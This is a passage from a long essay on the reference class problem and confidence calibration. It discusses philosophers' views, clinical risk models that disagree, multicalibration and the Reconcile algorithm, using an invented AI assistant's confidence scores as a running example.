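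Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes satisfy Reichenbach's and Salmon's criteria together. Classical model selection works poorly when there are more relevant features than cases, as with images that have many thousands of pixels. A model that uses all the features tends to overfit, and preventing this requires leaving out relevant ones. Large networks often avoid this problem because they can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz connects the many features with narrowness and the many cases with reliability. The usual training method also tends to find simple solutions that give irrelevant features little weight, which Buchholz connects with homogeneity.

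This argument concerns accurate predictions, such as the right label for a picture, and not probabilities. A network can label accurately and still output miscalibrated probabilities, as Guo and colleagues' image classifier did before they recalibrated it. The argument also makes the standard assumption that training cases and later cases come from the same distribution, which rules out dataset shift. Buchholz accepts that the reference class problem remains in many other situations, including those where training stops at a poor solution or small changes to the input cause errors.

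### When narrow classes overlap

Hájek and others have objected that there may be no single narrowest class with reliable data, a problem that arises in Reichenbach's own example. Forty-year-old men and people with tuberculosis are overlapping classes, but neither contains the other, so neither is narrower. The class of forty-year-old men with tuberculosis is narrower than both, but there may be no reliable figures for it.

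Suppose the assistant's developer has accuracy figures by difficulty and by language, but not for the two combined. A hard question from a first-language speaker could then get a score of 60% or 75%, depending on which set of figures the developer uses. Either way, the scores would be perfectly calibrated on the users as a whole.

*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that one can often draw a reasonably informative conclusion in such a case, although it reports that most philosophers have followed Reichenbach in holding that no inference is possible. In the invented example, the developer can count how many questions fall into each of the four combinations without knowing which answers were right. Given those counts and the separate accuracy figures, the assistant must have answered between 200 and 230 of the 350 hard questions from first-language speakers correctly,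 or 57% to 66%. That range excludes 75%, so the developer is not free to choose any figure.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

If a model automatically finds the right class, two good models should give the same person similar probabilities. Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2005), in *Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction*, tested this on 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They applied five logistic regression models with different predictors, three from earlier studies and two that they developed on these patients. The AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, was 0.76 to 0.78 for the older models and about 0.82 for the newer ones. Yet most pairs of models agreed poorly on individuals, with a kappa below 0.6, where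 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The older models also overestimated risk on average. Adjusting their intercepts corrected this but couldn't make models agree when they ranked patients differently.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of 3,855,660 English patients. Their first model used the same risk factors as QRISK2, which English doctors were using. They then added further risk factors, the calendar year and the patient's region, and finally used better estimates of missing measurements. Among women with a risk of 9–10% under the first model, the middle 95% had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% under the last. For men the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Doctors in England offer statins at a risk of 10%, so the choice of model could determine whether a patient was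 offered them. The C statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, hardly changed (0.86 to 0.87 for women).

But the C statistic measures only ranking, and much of the disagreement was about the overall level of risk. The largest cause was the calendar year, because the rate of heart disease and stroke was falling by about 4% a year and the first model ignored this trend. A defender of the narrowest class can reasonably treat this part of the disagreement as an error that the rule corrects, since the year is relevant and the data are plentiful. However, the range for women was already 7.7% to 16.1% before the model included the year.

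Models can give the same patient different probabilities even when they use the same predictors. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, applied five techniques with the same six predictors to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's probability was 3% in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 37% in a neural network. Part of the variation came from poor calibration, since the random forest tended to overestimate risks and another technique tended to underestimate them. The three techniques with equal AUCs agreed more closely, but they still gave one patient probabilities of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on both sides of the 2% threshold for further investigation.

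### How far more data and more features help

Defenders of the rule reply that these disagreements reflect limited information and should shrink as it grows. For sampling error, they are right. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, fitted the same kind of model to 1,000 random samples of each size and compared the risks that each patient received. For women with a risk of 9–10%, the typical gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was:

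- 14.4 points with 1,434 women, the minimum under a published sample-size formula
- 5.2 points with 10,000
- 1.6 points with 100,000

The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as the standard error formula implies. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, found the same pattern in the heart-attack data that Steyerberg and colleagues had used. They refitted a model with eight fixed predictors on resampled data. For a patient with a 20% risk, the predicted risk could be anywhere from about 0% to 80% if the original sample had 500 patients, but only 15% to 25% if it had all 40,830.

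More flexible models need more data to reach the same stability. In a simulation in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026), estimates for people with a true risk of 40–50% varied by 26 points across logistic regressions and 49 points across neural networks with two hidden layers when each model was fitted on 500 cases. With 5,000 cases, the estimates varied by 8 and 15 points. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate at both sizes. With the same 500 training cases, changing only the random numbers used in training moved the network's estimates by about 14 points.

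Better use of the features can also reduce disagreement. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on which network was used ranged from 1.2% for one set trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasounds. On the ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and raised the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, a larger network did not improve accuracy, and agreement barely changed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* shows that a large remaining disagreement is also useful, because it identifies a group on which further data will prove at least one model wrong.

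A larger sample can't settle a disagreement over which characteristics to record, and Pate and colleagues separate that choice from sampling error. Their 2019 models all used the same millions of records, yet adding characteristics still changed people's estimated risks by several points. The models had no data on diet or exercise, which might have changed the estimates again. A picture of a blood cell contains nearly everything needed to classify it, but a medical record contains only some of the causes of a heart attack ten years later. Two clinics that record different things about the same patient can therefore both follow Reichenbach's rule and estimate different risks, however many patients each has on file.

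## The view that no population is privileged

Two clinics can estimate different risks for the same patient without disagreeing about any fact, because each estimate can be the true frequency in a different class to which the patient belongs. On the sceptical view, no further fact makes one of these classes the right one, or makes one population the right one for calibrating a confidence score.

### A problem for every useful theory of probability

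Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a fault of frequentism, the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the main rival theories have versions of it too:

- The classical theory divides the possibilities into equally likely cases and counts them, but the answer depends on how we divide them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are.
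- The logical theory takes a probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. We then have to decide which evidence to include and how to describe it.
- The propensity theory takes a probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. We have to decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up.
- Subjectivism takes a probability to be a degree of belief. If beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, we have to decide which frequencies.

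Some versions of these theories avoid the problem. A subjectivist who requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another never has to choose a reference class. Hájek objects that such theories don't explain why probabilities should guide our reasoning and decisions. The same objection applies to a developer who says that 80% expresses how strongly the model favours its answer and has nothing to do with frequencies. Nobody could then show that the score was miscalibrated, but users would have no reason to rely on it.

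Hájek separates two problems. He calls one "metaphysical", and it concerns what the probability of a single case is. The other is "epistemological", and it concerns which probability we should use. His solution to the metaphysical problem reverses the usual order of definition. Textbooks start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek thinks that conditional probabilities are basic. In his example, a frequentist can give the probability that a man called John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but nobody can give it without such a condition. Asking for an unconditional probability is like asking how far away Boston is without saying from where.

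On this account, "80%" means "80% given that the case is treated as a member of a certain population", and the developer still has to specify the population. In the invented example, a hard question from a first-language speaker had five different frequencies, from 60% to 80%. They don't contradict one another, because each is conditional on a different population. When the developer lowers the score from 80% to 70%, the condition changes from "given that this is a benchmark question" to "given that this is a user's question".

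Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile below a score of 75%, so a user should accept an answer scored 80% and check one scored 63%. Both figures are true conditional probabilities for the hard question, but knowing this doesn't help the user decide whether to check the answer. Hájek is also pessimistic about finding a theory of the right reference class.

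Stating the condition may not be enough to determine the probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies to Hájek that two mortality tables can give different figures for an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Similarly, the clinical models gave the same patient probabilities of 3% and 37% from the same six predictors. To state a confidence score's condition fully, one would therefore have to name the method as well as the class.

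Some philosophers reject the view that no population is privileged. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, argues that physics supplies one fundamental space of possibilities, made up of all the positions and momenta that particles could have. On his account, probabilities are the long-run frequencies that almost all of these possible starting states would produce. But Hubert accepts that some ordinary uses of probability will need a different interpretation. The account also doesn't help a developer choose a population in practice, because nobody can calculate from the motion of particles how often an assistant will answer tax questions correctly.

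### Whether calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone

One way to decide which frequencies count is to choose a few important groups, such as those defined by race or sex, and calibrate the scores within each. Many writers on algorithmic fairness hold that a given score then "means the same thing" for members of every group, so a judge or doctor can take it at face value. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it assumes a solution to the reference class problem without defending one.

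In Hu's example, an algorithm gives everyone a risk score of 8, which stands for 80%. There are eight groups of equal size, and the predicted outcome occurs in each with the following frequency:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, since the frequency is 80% in each of those groups. They aren't calibrated by sex, because the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. For Emily, a white woman of 20, the frequency is 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Jamal, a Black man of 35, has the same score as Emily. It corresponds to the same frequency for both of them if we class them by race or age, but not by sex.

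The developer could add sex to the list. But as Hu's proof showed, only a perfect system can be calibrated in every group, because an imperfect one is miscalibrated on the group of cases it gets wrong.

A defender of group calibration can fairly object that nobody could pick out this group before learning the outcomes. But there are enough groups that we can pick out in advance to cause the same difficulty. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, we can define about 3.5 billion groups by specifying some or all of them, and most would contain too few people for us to check whether the score is calibrated.

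The Same Meaning picture also implies, implausibly, that race is the right reference class for everybody. If calibration by race determined what every score meant, learning that Jamal was over 65, or that Emily had a disability, could never be a reason to change our estimate of their risk.

Hu adds that finding the right classes would not solve the problem. Someone who could find each person's class could look up the frequency in that class directly and wouldn't need a guarantee of calibration within groups. Without a way to find the right classes, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the calibrated groups include them.

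Defenders could fall back on the weaker claim that women with a score of 8, as a group, have the outcome as often as men with a score of 8. Hu replies that an algorithm scores individuals, so there are no "woman scores" whose meaning we could compare. The weaker claim also doesn't help a judge or doctor interpret the score of the person in front of them, which is what made calibration attractive. A true statement about the average member of one of that person's groups is "cold comfort" to them.

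The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a claim stronger than this one but weaker than fairness to individuals in general. In his view, miscalibration by group seems to involve treating people differently because they belong to that group. Hu answers that this again assumes that the group determines what the score means. She also argues that a statistic can't show why someone received a wrong score. An algorithm usually combines many features, and a decision-maker who looks only at Emily's score doesn't treat her as a woman rather than as a 20-year-old. An algorithm might still fail someone because of their group, for example if it learned patterns from a majority that don't hold for a minority. But we would need social and technical facts, not just calibration figures, to establish this.

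Another option is to decide in advance which groups matter. Hu discusses an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which an algorithm assigns drivers a risk of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. The true risk for young drivers is 3.75% whatever their credit. For old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. Among drivers assigned the same risk, old drivers are therefore safer than young ones if their credit is good and more dangerous if it is bad. These differences offset each other, and Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups. Hu thinks this offers little to the old driver with good credit, who gains nothing when someone else is treated favourably. In the invented benchmark, errors on easy and hard questions offset each other in much the same way.

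Hu's argument about scores that predict what people will do also applies to confidence scores. A developer could recalibrate the invented assistant to give its answers a score of 75% for first-language users and 60% for the others. Each score would be calibrated within its group, but first-language users with a hard question would get a right answer only 63% of the time.

Hu allows that calibration could still be connected with fairness in some other way, or help investigators look for other kinds of unfairness. But she thinks even multicalibration, which adds many more groups, makes progress only as far as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

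### Choosing the cases by what is at stake

Höltgen shares the scepticism about true probabilities but not the pessimism. In his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method with two parts. An abstraction reduces the situation to a few features, and a predictor turns those features into a number. A weather service, for example, measures temperature and air pressure and puts the figures into a computer model.

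Even the odds in a casino depend on what the gambler ignores. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the usual assumption that every pocket is equally likely, and they used it successfully in casinos.

If probabilities are constructions, we need some other reason to rely on them than that they match the true ones. Höltgen's reason is calibration, which he defines more broadly than the formula P(correct | score = p) = p. He calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it:

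Σ p_i = Σ y_i.

The hypothetical assistant gives a score of 70% to each of 900 user questions and answers 630 of them correctly, which matches the sum of the scores. The usual definition of calibration requires such a match separately within each set of cases with the same score.

A total shows how many answers will be right but not which ones. That is enough for people who care equally about every case. Höltgen proves that if some cases matter more, we should group them by what is at stake. When predictions are calibrated on each group of cases with equal stakes, the total gain or loss they predict is exactly the total that people will experience. This is because all right answers within a group have the same value, as do all wrong answers, so the total depends only on the number of each, which calibrated predictions give.

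To see why the sorting matters, suppose that a wrong answer to an easy question costs the invented assistant's users £20 and a wrong answer to a hard question costs them £200. If they accept every answer, they can predict their losses from a single score of 70%, or from separate scores of 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones:

| Questions | Predicted loss, single score | Predicted loss, separate scores | Actual loss |
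|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | £1,800 | £600 | £600 |
| 600 hard | £36,000 | £48,000 | £48,000 |
| Total | £37,800 | £48,600 | £48,600 |

The single score is calibrated for the users as a whole, but it underestimates their losses by £10,800 because most of the wrong answers are on questions where mistakes cost more. If every wrong answer cost the same, both sets of scores would predict the total correctly. The cost of a wrong answer therefore helps determine which groups of questions need their own calibration.

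Höltgen also uses the result to explain why people want scores to be calibrated in the usual sense. In his example, someone without an umbrella on a rainy day loses 3 units of utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome, and someone carrying one on a dry day loses 1. Carrying an umbrella is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, so that it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast and so on, no other cut-off gives a better total. Somebody who minds rain more can use a lower cut-off with the same forecasts. But if umbrellas are less useful in high winds, the stakes vary from day to day, and the forecasts would also have to be calibrated on windy days.

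As in Hu's proof, only a perfect predictor can meet too strict a requirement. For d yes-or-no decisions, there are 2^d possible combinations of choices. Höltgen notes that correctly predicting the result of every combination would require knowing every outcome in advance. He thinks people can instead compare a few sensible policies, such as different cut-offs, for which calibration is a realistic aim.

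They also need a reason to expect that a method will stay calibrated. Höltgen proves that most large samples from a population have about the same average error as the population. If a method's scores are too low by 20 percentage points on average in the population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an error smaller than 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. This supports relying on a good record only if the record is like a random sample from the cases to come. Dataset shift breaks that condition, which is why the invented benchmark shows no error on its 900 questions although the score is 10 points too high for the users.

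Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and we can choose one that is likely to be calibrated on the sets we care about. Like the expected-loss argument, this works better for a hospital than for a general-purpose assistant, whose users care about different sets of questions. On Höltgen's account, the assistant's developer has no puzzle about probability to solve, but still has to settle the conflict between users' interests.

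### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about having a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to" 87% by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. In 2017, the statistician Philip Dawid asked whether Jolie and her doctors were right to interpret this figure as her own risk, and Höltgen takes up his question.

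There are reasons to doubt that the group's frequency applies to Jolie. A frequentist who gives her that figure has to assume that she is like the other women in every relevant respect. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief need only assume that they know nothing that sets her apart from the others. But a doctor usually does know such things, including a patient's age and family history. Adding these facts would change the figure, and it might not converge as we added more.

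Höltgen answers that they were right, as long as they understood that the figure depended on a model and was not a discovered fact about Jolie. All probabilities depend on a method in this way, so in his view the 87% is as much her own risk as any other figure could be. Doctors who sorted patients into different categories might have given her a different figure, which would have been her own risk in the same sense.

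Dawid considered a stricter standard that requires forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of cases one can identify from the available information. This standard makes the probabilities almost unique, but only relative to that information. Höltgen observes that it can amount to requiring calibration on single cases.

The result about total losses is of limited use to someone in Jolie's position, because it concerns sums over many decisions with similar stakes, and few people decide more than once whether to have a mastectomy. Höltgen acknowledges that we can't count on calibration over so few cases. He suggests that a good record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but that it may be sensible to be more cautious than with many small decisions. A person who asks an assistant one question about a dangerous drug interaction is in a similar position. The assistant's good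 record over thousands of questions is some evidence that this answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, correct answers to other users won't make up for the error.

### Several defensible numbers, but not any number

The sceptical view holds that several numbers are defensible for a single case. It doesn't follow that any number is as good as any other, though people who accept the sceptical view sometimes go on to claim this. That much stronger claim would make recalibration pointless.

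A developer can defend any of the five figures for the hard question from a first-language speaker by naming the class that the figure comes from. A developer who displayed 95% could try the same defence by collecting 19 questions that the assistant answered correctly and one that it didn't. Any fraction is the frequency in some class if we choose the members after seeing the outcomes. But such a class is useless for prediction, because nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it. No class that the developer can recognise beforehand supports a score of 95% for this question.

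Some defensible numbers also serve a given purpose better than others. By the Brier scores calculated earlier, 70% is better than 80% as a single score for all users, and separate scores are better still. Anyone with the same data and purpose would get the same ranking. People can disagree about the purpose, but once they agree on it, they can still be wrong about which number serves it best.

None of the three sceptical philosophers accepts the stronger claim. Hájek thinks that a case has different probabilities under different conditions, but that each condition limits what the probability can be. He objects that theories that escape the reference class problem constrain our reasoning too little, and a theory that allowed any number would constrain it least. Hu argues that a group such as "white people" is very likely the wrong reference class for many individuals, which would make no sense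 if all classes were equally good. She also accepts that calibration in more groups may make predictions more accurate. Höltgen denies that there is an ideal algorithm, because there are no true probabilities to find, but he maintains that some algorithms serve a particular goal better than others. He also holds that calibrated predictions lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones that distinguish cases equally well.

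The developer of the invented assistant can therefore say that 70% is more accurate than 80% for the users' questions taken together. On Höltgen's account, the developer should even switch to 70% if they care about the users' total losses and every question has the same stakes. To this extent, the sceptic and the defender of the population using the system give the same advice, but they disagree about whether 80% was a mistake. The sceptic thinks 80% was correct for benchmark questions and the mistake was displaying it to people asking other questions.

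## The view that one score can answer to many populations

The three views so far assume that a score is calibrated for one population at a time. A developer might instead look for scores that are calibrated for the benchmark, for all users and for each group of users at once, which would remove the need to choose among them. The invented assistant can't achieve this while it gives every answer the same score, but it might if its scores varied with the kind of question.

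Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), who were concerned with fairness, named this property multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Suppose few people in a disadvantaged community repay their loans, and a bank's model gives everyone there the same low probability of repaying. The score is calibrated for the community as a whole, but creditworthy people there can't get a loan. If the bank's data are good enough to identify them, multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated for them too.

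A score is multicalibrated on a collection of groups, to within a tolerance α, if the observed frequency at each score level in each group is within α of the score. The formal definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because some score levels contain too few cases to check.

### The algorithm

The procedure for reaching multicalibration is simple:

1. Pick a group and a score level, and find the observed frequency among the group's cases at that level.
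2. If the gap between score and frequency exceeds the tolerance, shift those scores by the gap.
3. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give every case a starting score of 50%, but a developer can also start from existing scores. In the example of the invented assistant, all 900 user questions start with a score of 80%. The procedure uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points and four groups: easy questions, hard questions, first-language users and later-language users.

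| Step | Cases corrected | Share of all questions | New score | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80% | 0.2200 |
| 1 | Hard questions scored 80% | 67% | 60% | 0.1933 |
| 2 | Easy questions scored 80% | 33% | 90% | 0.1900 |
| 3 | Later-language users' questions scored 90% | 6% | 80% | 0.1894 |

The largest remaining gap is 4 points, for hard questions from later-language users, so the procedure stops. Nobody had listed "easy questions from later-language users" as a group. The procedure found them because, after step 2, they were the only questions from those users with a score of 90%.

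The developer then has to score new questions, whose answers nobody has checked. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a practical solution in which the developer saves the corrections as an ordered list and applies them one at a time. The score for a new easy question from a later-language user would start at 80%, rise to 90% and return to 80%.

### Why the algorithm stops

Each step lowers the Brier score. By the formula in the expected-loss argument, a score of q adds (q − f)² to the average Brier score of cases with an observed frequency of f, and moving q to f removes this term. If these cases make up a share μ of the total, the overall Brier score falls by

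μ × (q − f)².

For step 1, this is 2/3 × 0.2², or about 0.027. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* proves that the same formula holds when the scores within a group differ and all shift by the average gap.

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the steps must end. If the developer ignores any combination of group and score level with less than 5% of the questions, each step lowers the Brier score by at least 0.05 × 0.05², or 0.000125. Starting from 0.22, there can be at most 1,760 steps, though the assistant needed three.

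This reasoning treats the observed frequencies as exact. With a sample, the procedure may correct chance patterns, and the risk is greater than usual because earlier results determine which cases it checks next. Drawing a new sample for every step would avoid the problem but use a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead borrow a technique from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. At each check, the algorithm submits its current average score and receives the sample's frequency only if the two are far apart. The number of labelled cases it needs then grows in proportion to

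log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the requirement, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

The final scores can depend on the order of the corrections. If the developer corrects the scores for later-language users first and then those for easy and hard questions, a hard question from a first-language speaker gets a score of 63% instead of 60%. Both sets of scores pass every check, so multicalibration does not determine one correct probability for that question.

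### Groups that the data can check

Hu proved that only a perfect system is calibrated in every group. This doesn't rule out multicalibration, which requires calibration only in a chosen collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that contain a large enough share of the population and that a simple rule, such as a combination of four characteristics or a small decision tree, can identify from the recorded data.

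They defend the restriction with an example about rain. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. On the two dry days, the forecast was 80% and the frequency of rain was zero. But nobody could have told those two days from the other eight beforehand, so the forecaster did nothing wrong. Likewise, the confidence scores on the assistant's 270 wrong answers were not mistakes if nothing on record distinguishes those answers from the right ones.

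Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can define 3.5 billion groups. The data requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from four groups to 3.5 billion multiplies it by only about 16 if the smallest group's share stays the same. But most of the 3.5 billion groups would be too small to include, so there would be no guarantee for them. Computing time is also a problem because the basic algorithm has to check every group. Shortcuts exist for some collections of groups with a convenient structure, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

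Hu's example of Emily and Jamal shows that the algorithm can worsen the scores of people in a group that the developer leaves out of the collection. Everyone in the example starts with a score of 80%. Suppose the collection contains only groups defined by a single characteristic (race, age or sex), and the tolerance is again 5 points. The algorithm raises all the men's scores to 92.5% and lowers all the women's to 67.5%, after which no group has a gap of more than 2.5 points. Emily's new score is close to the 70% frequency among white women of 20. But Jamal's original score matched the 80% frequency among Black men of 35, so his new score is 12.5 points too high for that class. The average Brier score still improves. If the collection also includes groups defined by race and age together, the algorithm returns Jamal's score to 80%.

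### One individual and many

Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics can't determine the probability for one individual. They illustrate this with Bolinger's version of the Gatecrashers case. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 have paid. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the Boy Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. There are no statistics on other Canadian Boy Scouts that we could use to choose among these figures.

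These numbers settle the question. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Boy Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 12 people had paid, the counts would leave the question open, as Roth and Tolbert intend.

Roth and Tolbert claim that the reference class problem does not grow when a model makes thousands of predictions. In one of their examples, a hospital predicts which patients will need to return and sends nurses to visit those with the highest risk. If two models fitted the evidence equally well but gave very different risks to many patients, the hospital would have no good reason to visit one model's high-risk patients rather than the other's. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. They argue that a hospital with enough data never has to accept such disagreement, because it can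 use the disagreement to correct the models.

The procedure, called Reconcile, comes from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Let ε be the largest difference that the hospital is willing to tolerate. Reconcile then works as follows:

1. Collect the cases on which the models differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a fraction ε of the total, stop.
2. Divide them into those where the first model's score is higher and those where the second's is. At least one of these two groups contains half or more of the disagreements.
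3. Find the observed frequency in that group. The models' average scores there differ by more than ε, so at least one of them misses the frequency by more than ε/2.
4. Shift that model's scores in the group by the amount of its error, and start again.

In the full version, the algorithm compares both groups and both models in each round and makes the correction that lowers the Brier score most. By the formula for a single step, each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)², so this version must also stop after finitely many rounds.

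Reconcile can settle a dispute from the section on narrow classes. One developer scored the assistant's answers by difficulty and another by the user's language, and they gave a hard question from a first-language speaker 60% and 75%. With ε set at 5 points and labels for all 900 user questions, Reconcile takes three rounds:

| Questions | Observed frequency | Difficulty score, before and after | Language score, before and after |
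|---|---|---|---|
| First-language, easy | 92% | 90%, 90% | 75%, 92.5% |
| First-language, hard | 63% | 60%, 60% | 75%, 63% |
| Later-language, easy | 80% | 90%, 80% | 60%, 77.5% |
| Later-language, hard | 56% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |

The two sets of scores are now within 3 points of each other everywhere, and both have a Brier score of 0.189, down from 0.190 and 0.205. The 75% figure did not hold when compared with the 350 hard questions that first-language users asked.

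Roth and Tolbert consider two models that each start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. They estimate that making the models agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale. The theorem in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* includes the constants and gives a limit of 25,600 rounds for the same settings. Neither the number of rounds nor the amount of data needed depends on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. The labelled cases must be ones that the developers did not use to train either model.

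This helps explain why the clinical models gave the same patients different risks even though they were about equally accurate. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, such disagreements arise because researchers look for the best model of a fixed type, such as a logistic regression with certain predictors, and several models of that type can be about equally good. Reconcile can produce a model that is better than any of them but doesn't belong to a standard type. A hospital that can collect enough further data on its patients therefore need not treat the choice between two equally accurate models as arbitrary.

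### Agreement and truth

Reconcile guarantees that the models agree, but both can still be wrong. Both of the developers' scores are 60% for hard questions from later-language users, but the assistant answers only 56% of those questions correctly. Reconcile does not check these questions because the scores already agree on them.

No amount of data would reveal the true probability for a single case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* compares a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, each day's probability is 0 or 1, but weather records would look the same in both worlds.

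The models may also still disagree about some people. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* imagines Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models give different probabilities. Kasey gains nothing from the models' agreement about the other 99%. The paper argues that because few people are in Kasey's position, an institution can afford to refer them to a panel of experts or to use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. A company could similarly have a person check a chatbot's answers when two reconciled scores disagree. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't determine Kasey's probability.

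The claim that there are few such people also depends on where the data come from. According to a footnote in the paper, the 99% refers to the distribution from which the developers sampled. The paper assumes that this distribution matches the real population. If it doesn't, the models may disagree about many people of a kind that was rare in the sample.

Reconcile settles disagreements between people who accept the same source of data, but for confidence scores that assumption is in dispute. Suppose one developer gives every answer 80% and another gives every answer 70%. They disagree on every question, so Reconcile checks the observed frequency of correct answers across all of them. If it uses the benchmark's 900 questions, the frequency is 80% and the second developer has to change the score. If it uses the users' 900 questions, the frequency is 70% and the first developer has to change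 it. Reconcile can't determine which source the developers should accept.

### Scores that survive a change of population

In some cases, the developer doesn't need to choose which population the calibration data comes from. Scores of 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones stay calibrated when the mix of easy and hard questions changes, so the developer could fit them on the benchmark alone and they would still be calibrated for users.

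*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to other cases of covariate shift. The usual method is to reweight the old cases, which requires a new set of weights for each new population. Kim and colleagues instead fit one multicalibrated model on the old population and average its predictions over the new one.

This works because of a simple identity. Let w(x) be how common an input x is in the new population divided by how common it is in the old one. Then

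average of (outcome − score) in the new population = average of w(x) × (outcome − score) in the old one.

If the average on the right is close to zero for every weighting w in some large collection, the average score will be close to the observed frequency in every population these weightings describe, including populations the developer has never seen. With the assistant's single score of 80%, the errors of +10 points on easy questions and −20 on hard ones cancel on the benchmark, but they average −10 points under the users' weights of 1/2 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones. With separate scores of 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones, both errors are zero, so they average zero under any weighting.

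Kim and colleagues prove that their estimate for a new population is nearly as accurate as one from reweighting. The difference is at most the tolerance α plus a term for how far the best available weighting is from the true one. The theorem guarantees only that the average score is about right in the new population. Answers scored 90% may still be right more or less than 90% of the time. The full algorithm also checks score levels separately, which gives a stronger guarantee.

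They tested the method on two American health surveys, using one to estimate how many people in the other died within 15 years. Death rates in the two surveys were 27.7% and 17.6%, so assuming they were equal gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest to 1.1 and a multicalibrated one to 0.5. The multicalibrated forest was also closer than the ordinary one in 11 of 12 groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom its error was 2.2 points and the ordinary forest's was 0.5.

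In a second experiment, on voting in the 2014 US midterm elections, Kim and colleagues created artificial populations that differed more and more from the original survey. A model they multicalibrated with decision trees still had low error when a decision tree also described the shift, but had considerable error when the shift followed a logistic curve. A multicalibrated score is thus reliable only for shifts like those its collection covers.

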